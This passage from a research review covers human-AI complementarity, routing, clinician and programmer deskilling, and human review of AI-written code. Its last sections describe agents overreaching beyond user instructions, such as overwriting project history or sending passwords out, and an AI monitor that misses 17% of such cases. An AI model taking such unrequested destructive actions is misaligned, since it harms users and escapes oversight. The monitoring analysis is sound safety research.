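Still, both forms of assistance changed the two conditional accuracies in the same directions, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers is consistent with this pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers on items where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

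### Why a perfect router would reach 78%

People and AI complement each other when they make different mistakes. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, and unassisted raters were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. A perfect router, which always picks the correct answer whenever Sonnet or the raters have it, would therefore reach 78.0% accuracy. With Gemini instead of Sonnet, it would reach 76.6%.

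That ceiling overstates what a real router could achieve, because some of the correct human answers are lucky guesses. If every question had a yes-or-no answer and the raters tossed coins, they would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, and a perfect router would reach about 83%, even though the coin tosses contain no information. Many of the real questions were harder to guess, so luck explains less of the 12.7%, but no real router could recover the part due to luck.

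The comparison with a second AI is a better sign that people add something. Human errors correlated less with each model's errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). On seven of the eight task sets, unassisted people were right on more of the items Sonnet got wrong than Gemini was, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful if it makes mistakes on different items.

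### Why the tested routers gained almost nothing

A real router doesn't know which answer is correct, so it has to rely on clues such as confidence. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence signals, calibration methods and human-AI pairings. On average, the best rule for each combination was 0.3 points less accurate than the better member of the pair alone. Even this overstates the routers' accuracy, because the researchers picked each rule after seeing its test results. The most accurate combination paired Sonnet with unassisted raters and scored 68.0% on the test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect router.

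The confidence signals were too weak. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's scored 0.68, and agreement among the human raters scored 0.64. One rule sent 83 more of Sonnet's items to people than a simple comparison of confidence did, which fixed 17 errors and introduced 16. The same kind of rule, fitted to Gemini, never used the human answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

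People made many of their most useful corrections where the AI was confidently wrong. On unsafe tasks for the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people got right. The router treated this consistency as confidence and kept Sonnet's answers. The bank OCBC had the same problem with invoices that a model systematically misread.

Assistance also made routing harder, because a router can choose a human correction only if the rater makes one, and assisted raters made fewer corrections. Shi and colleagues suggest having raters decide first, or showing them the evidence an AI has found without its verdict. They cite an earlier fact-checking study in which showing only the evidence helped people judge when to rely on the AI.

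### Why one study found routing useful and the other did not

Part of the explanation is the quality of the confidence scores. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the AI on almost 42,000 statements of a single kind and learned people's strengths from about 45,000 judgements. Shi and colleagues had fewer than 800 training items from six different sets of tasks and applied each fitted rule to all eight sets. The same 80% confidence may correspond to different levels of accuracy for cultural facts and deceptive messages. Even after calibration, stated confidence typically differed from actual accuracy by 14 to 18 points within a single set.

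The tasks also differed in how useful the AI's uncertainty was. In fact-checking, it marked statements that people could judge better than the AI. This was much less true of deception. Xu and colleagues found that confidence signals did no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers in their three deception tasks. Their routing improved accuracy by 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%.

The two studies also used different baselines. Agarwal and colleagues compared their rule with the AI alone on one task. The other study compared each router with whichever source turned out to be better on that set of tasks, which an organisation would not know in advance, and found an average loss of 0.3 points. The results are not far apart when both are compared with the AI alone across all items. The fact-checking rule gained 1.6 points, and the best pairing in the other study gained about one.

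Routing by confidence therefore looks most useful for a single, repeated task with many known answers. Invoice processing may qualify, especially since OCBC got much better separation by adding evidence other than the model's own confidence. Little evidence yet supports using one confidence threshold across a mixed workload, or trusting it to find deception.

### The earlier picture from 106 experiments

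These modest gains are consistent with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured as Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

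The result depended on who was stronger at the start. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
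| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. These showed an average gain that could be due to chance.

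The same team has since automated the review, using AI agents to find and analyse new experiments on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Experiments that divided the labour between people and AI had better results, which is consistent with the gains from routing in fact-checking. But those experiments may differ from the others in other ways, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

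Critics of the 2024 review argue that it underestimates what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the same studies and found that most gave participants little chance to learn to tell when the AI was reliable. Human-AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people whether they had been right, though the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got this feedback and worse results when they did not. Feedback was not enough for the fact-checkers, who saw the right answer after every statement and still gave the AI too little weight.

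Both reviews measure overall performance, so they cannot show how many of the AI's errors people caught. They show that involving a person can lower accuracy, and the argument for removing people altogether starts from that finding.

### The case for full automation

A reviewer reduces errors only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 items wrong and the reviewer corrects 40% of those, or 20. The reviewer can then wrongly override at most 20 of the 950 correct answers, or 2.1%, before doing more harm than good. If the AI gets only 10 items wrong and the reviewer still corrects 40% of them, the limit falls to 0.4%. The recruiters with the stronger AI seem to have overturned about 22% of its correct recommendations.

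On these terms, an organisation should let a sufficiently accurate AI work alone, because this would reduce errors and save the cost of review. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is predicted to fall from 86.4% to 83.0% if people see its estimates and have the final say on every statement. The theory of Amin and colleagues also implies that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves, unless people also get better at using it. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study in which radiologists did no better overall with a highly capable AI, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight.

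The argument for automation is strong where all errors are about equally serious, the organisation has measured both the AI and its reviewers, and the work does not change. It is weaker when people are better at some of the tasks, even if the AI is more accurate on average. Sonnet was more accurate than the unassisted raters across all the items in the study by Shi and colleagues, so a decision based on that average would have automated the household robot's safety checks too. But on tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that people accepted. Because the robot could start a fire, accepting an unsafe task is worse than refusing a few safe ones.

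Full automation also removes the evidence that would show when it has stopped working. A confidence score is based on the AI's past accuracy, so it can stay high after a rule changes, as it could have for the consultancy's $45,000 invoice. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate an AI as conditions slowly change, but this requires new items with known answers. A company that automates the cases its AI is confident about therefore needs to have people judge a random sample of them without seeing the AI's answer, and check any disagreement between the two against the supplier's record and the current policy.

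## Skill loss among endoscopists and programmers who work with AI

To judge a random sample of cases without seeing an AI's answers, people must be able to do the work unaided. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose this ability once machines did the work that kept them in practice. Researchers have begun to test whether AI has the same effect on doctors and programmers.

Someone who performs badly without AI may have lost a skill they once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this deskilling and attributes it to long disuse. Or they may never have learned the skill, because an AI did the work that would have taught them. They may also still have the skill but not use it, because they are used to the AI directing their attention. Practice can restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs teaching, and someone who still has it but doesn't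 use it may only need a reason to start again.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the colon with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video.

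*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared detection at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

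| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

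The last column is harder to explain, because endoscopists found adenomas slightly less often with AI on than before they had it, although this difference could be due to chance. Either their own detection had declined by more than the AI added, or something else had lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group have got worse from using it on other days.

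### Workload, patients and habits

Several things changed at the centres besides the AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland suspending its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from waiting lists. The count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, so total workload may have grown less than that number did. But patients from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier ones in ways the records do not show.

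The later group included more men and more sedated patients, which would normally raise detection, but was slightly younger, which would lower it. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, so they could not check whether doctors had hurried. The biggest falls in detection were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drop back by themselves.

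*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the secondary measures did not decline significantly, which would be odd if doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, in line with the detection rate, and the decline narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Advanced adenomas did not fall, but they were so rare that the confidence interval includes a change of nearly half in either direction.

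Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and asked whether they had changed their habits instead. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed something similar, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can rely on the AI to spot growths may spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole surface of the colon or deciding what to do about a growth. This becomes dangerous if they do not go back to searching carefully when the AI is off. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, which both sides cite, found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the image when they had AI. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

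### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory confirmation.

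| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a substantial lasting loss is possible. AI had not improved this group's detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

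Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) complicates this explanation. At a Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms, endoscopists worked both with and without it for three years, and their detection rate without it did not decline. Those who started with high rates kept improving. However, three years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss, and because every endoscopist used AI, nobody knows how they would have developed without it.

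Detection can also decline within a single day, which is too fast to be a loss of skill. In a Montreal study, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, adenoma detection with AI was 49.9% in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day. The endoscopists may have tired of the alerts, since their detection with AI fell to the unassisted level but not below it.

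The Polish result is the only direct evidence of clinical deskilling that Sánchez found. It is a reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it does not show whether they lost skill or changed their habits, and the later studies make a large, lasting loss less likely. None of these studies counted growths that the AI had failed to mark. Detection without AI is the nearest substitute, because endoscopists also have to find unmarked growths without help.

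### Programmers who learn with an AI's help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who did not yet have the skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole correct answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

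According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the summary's 17. The difference is statistically significant in both accounts (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

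The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill that someone reviewing an AI's code needs most. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but they offer a plausible reason for the gap. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

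Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
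| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. The assistant thus didn't impair everyone's learning, apparently because some people kept doing the thinking themselves. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. Each group also had only two to seven people, so the group averages are very imprecise.

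Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it does not measure what people would know after months of using the library at work. It also tested knowledge that helps people catch errors, but not whether they caught an AI's errors.

### Understanding one's own code

Current coding tools leave less for the programmer to do than that chat assistant did. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users built a more accurate game in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code, although they could inspect every edit and read a summary of it. All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better than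 the chatbot users overall, and did worse than chatbot users whose first version had been equally accurate.

These students lacked knowledge of a particular program, which even an expert has to build up again for each project. In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, so general skill still helped. Students who pasted in the instructions as prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

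Other experiments suggest that the effect is not specific to code. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which those who had used AI for tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension did worse and gave up more often once they no longer had it.

Some evidence from colonoscopy points against skill loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study included only six people. The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway did not end up worse either, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. These results probably differ from those in programming partly because a trainee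 endoscopist with AI still has to steer the camera and search the colon, while a programmer can hand over the whole task.

### How the catch rate falls over months

To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the item properly and recognise what is wrong. The catch rate is therefore the share of errors they examine properly multiplied by the share of those they recognise. The figures below are invented to show how each skill problem affects the catch rate.

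| | Errors examined | Examined errors recognised | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, attentive reviewer | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| The same reviewer, no longer using the skill | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| The same reviewer after losing some skill | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| New reviewer who never acquired the skill | 80% | 40% | 32% |

Complacency can make reviewers check less within minutes, as in the flight simulator experiments, and over months this can become a habit. *Programming by Chat* (2026), which analyzed 11,579 real coding sessions, found that developers rarely named the cause of a fault. They often told the AI only that something was still not working and left the diagnosis to it. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported stepping through code with a debugger much less often when they used AI, but finding and fixing bugs about as often.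 They may still be able to diagnose faults by hand, but the less they do it, the more likely they are to lose the skill.

A team's catch rate can fall even if no individual gets worse. Suppose a team has ten skilled reviewers who each catch 60% of errors. Every year two of them leave, and two people who learned the job with AI and catch 32% take their place. The team's catch rate falls to about 54% after one year, 49% after two and 32% after five.

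Managers are unlikely to notice skill loss from the finished work, which stays good as long as the AI does. In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu, Belem and Fu (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026) found that people's results with AI overstated how well they would do without it. A company could learn more by giving reviewers items with known errors and telling them to look for the errors. Reviewers who find the errors in this test but miss similar ones in daily work have the skill but are not using it. If they miss errors in both, an earlier test would show whether they lost the skill or never had it.

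### Practice without AI and other remedies

Doctors most often propose scheduled work without AI as a remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees.

Nobody has compared staff who regularly practise without AI with staff who use it all the time. Endoscopists at the Polish centres got this practice unintentionally, because they did 47% of colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If the fall in detection was a real effect of AI, working without it almost half the time did not prevent it. Endoscopists at the Japanese centre in effect rotated between rooms with and without AI, in a similar split, and their detection did not decline. No study has compared rotation with a fixed assignment.

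Training on known AI failures has slightly more support, because it made people check an aid more thoroughly in the simulated plant experiment. This addresses people's failure to use a skill they already have. The experiment did not test whether such training preserves a skill over months or teaches a new one.

Aviation regulators have long worried about skill loss too. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when workload was low. A 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that such practice should involve more than handling the controls. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well, but without automation they had more trouble with the cognitive tasks of keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. The study did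 not test whether following the regulator's advice prevents skill loss. Reviewers of AI output depend mostly on cognitive skills, so a clerk who practises by typing in invoice data would gain less than one who has to decide whether each invoice should be paid.

Employers could also change how people use AI while they learn. In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly varied the cost of asking for help and found that even a small cost led people to ask less often. Those who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more skill, but this link is a correlation, as it is among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

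An audit of colonoscopies done without AI would need about 820 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each before AI was introduced, so a hospital could monitor a department this way but not an individual doctor. Tests with known answers need fewer cases because every case can contain something to find.

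## Software developers who review code and actions produced by AI

The programmers who learned Trio with an AI's help wrote short programs themselves, but many developers now leave most of the writing to AI and spend their time deciding whether to accept the result. They do this in three arrangements, often within the same team.

In code completion, a tool such as GitHub Copilot proposes the next few lines as the developer types. The developer sees the suggestion in place, knows what the code should do and can reject it before it enters the program. These checks are small but frequent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that Copilot users spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

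In code review, a developer submits a finished change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. The reviewer sees which lines changed and a description of why. They can stop a mistake until the change is merged, but after that someone has to notice the problem and fix it, possibly after it has affected customers. Reviewing a pull request takes more effort than checking a suggestion because the reviewer has to work out what somebody else's code does.

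In the newest arrangement, a developer gives an agent a task and supervises while it reads files, edits code and runs commands, sometimes for hours. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The developer sees a stream of activity and occasional requests for permission. A command that deletes data or sends a password to an outside service does its damage immediately and may leave no trace in the code, so the developer has to watch throughout the task to stop such commands before they run.

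### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

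The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use raised output by about half. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not submit more pull requests by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

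Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the company handed much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
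| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than these shares suggest because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. About 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, so almost all the extra reviews were approvals that left no sign of scrutiny. These approvals were not necessarily careless, because a sound change may need no comment.

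After adjusting for size, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments than those changes and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The decline in human review therefore seems to come more from the volume of work than from special trust in the AI.

Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall turnaround recovered because fewer changes received commented reviews.

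### Why reversions miss many errors

Developers can undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at the company. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that reviewers were still catching errors.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Unexploited security holes and code that works but is hard to maintain do not lead to reverts. The share of pull requests reverted can also stay flat while the number of failures grows. The researchers estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

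He and colleagues also looked for later bug fixes. Within a week of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same collection of code than after other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so authors seem to have been busier in general during those weeks. The data did not show whether a fix repaired the earlier change, and the test left out fixes by other people.

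Counting every escaped error would still not be enough to calculate the share of errors that people catch. If the AI makes fewer errors, or an automated reviewer catches some first, the number of escaped errors can stay level while people catch a much smaller share.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. In the survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said easier. While 47% said they now settled more often for a less thorough review than they wanted, 19% said they did so less often. Only about 9% of the people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more willing to answer.

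About half the respondents said code authors were now more often unable to explain a change, twice as many as said this was less common. Reviewers used to adjust their scrutiny to the author's experience and record. One interviewee said every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because a reviewer can't tell how closely the author looked at it.

The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI software from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the changes with it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific contributors. How quickly developers accept changes also varies with the type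 of change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that developers accepted half of the successful performance fixes written by agents within about an hour.

### "Looks Fine to Me"

Unlike these studies, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of the AI's errors people caught. In a laboratory, 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python programming skill as intermediate, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests on two. On the other two, it passed the tests but contained a "silent" defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

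In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but a reviewer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance was zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a catch rate of 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

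| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop-off was between general and specific checking, as many people reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its code without working out what might be wrong. In five cases, they had the evidence but misread it.

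Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although part of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Catch rates ranged from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. They also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average would change with a different set of defects.

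The researchers did not compare interface designs, so the study cannot show which features help. They suggest that software could show what a passed test establishes and which requirements no test covers. Two events in the experiment do offer clues. The catch rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants learned how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain some of the increase. People also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, compared with one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to that second figure, but it fits the older finding that people monitor a machine less when it keeps working.

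### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, calls reviewing AI output a "verification burden". *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her explaining that a person creating something generally knows when it is done, while a person checking it does not. The checker does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. They must choose what to examine and when to stop, and they remain responsible for the result.

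It is hard to decide when to stop checking a change, because each check takes as much effort as the last but removes less risk, and the risk never reaches zero. For example, if a change has a 10% chance of containing a serious error and each check has a 50% chance of revealing it, the chance that an error remains is 5.3% (0.05/0.95) after one clean check, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three. This calculation assumes that every check looks at something new, so it doesn't apply to someone who runs the same tests again, who feels more certain without having learned anything.

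Supervising agents can be demanding even when they reduce a developer's workload. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activities included understanding code they had not written and judging whether the agent's output was correct and complete.

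### How often people stop an agent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of an agent's requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting. Users can compare a plan with what they intended, whereas a single command may mean little out of context. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

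Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The overall figure may be lower than it would be among developers protecting their own systems, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to human approval. These factors don't explain the decline during a session as easily.

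Many developers stop reading permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder, new users auto-approve all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

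*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its finished response in 45.7%, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. Developers could object only to problems they noticed, however. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code, yet a scanning tool found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of that code, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways that affected these rates.

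Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to take more care than others when approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without a close look more often (70%) than those who had not (43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents.

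### What tests and automated reviewers hide

Automated tests run the code the same way every time and compare the results with expected ones, so the reviewer doesn't have to recheck behaviour that someone has already specified. They don't check behaviour that nobody thought to specify. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues about an AI's fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the fix. If the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and a pass then shows only that the two match.

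An AI reviewer can comment on code that has no tests, and it removes many small faults before a person looks. Most developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues thought using AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers are keener to use AI. At least half the time, more than half said, the AI's comments missed important issues, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had become too shallow because they relied on it. The developers suggested remedies for most of the problems with AI review but none for overreliance.

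An AI reviewer also makes it harder to tell how much independent checking a change has had. In the study of raters, two AI models tended to make the same mistakes, more so than a person and a model did, so an AI's approval of another AI's code is weaker evidence that the code is sound than it appears. He and colleagues did not measure how many errors the automated reviewers caught. A company could measure this by testing them on past changes with known faults.

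The change to review practice that developers rated most helpful was having authors check their own work, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review it. This shifts the burden to the author, who should know what the code change is for. Nobody has yet tested whether it leads to fewer errors.

### Approval only for risky actions

The third kind of support reduces the number of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code can read files and edit code within the project without a check. A separate AI model judges most other actions, such as running commands, and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

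In early tests, this model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person asked to approve every action would see one dangerous request in 1,000. At the tested rates, a person who saw only the actions the model flagged would get about 48 requests, of which eight, or one in six, would be dangerous. This should help the person pay attention, because people find targets more easily when targets are more common. However, about two dangerous actions would run without human review.

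In most of the misses, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A careful developer is well placed to catch these errors because they know what they meant, but the filter hides the errors from them.

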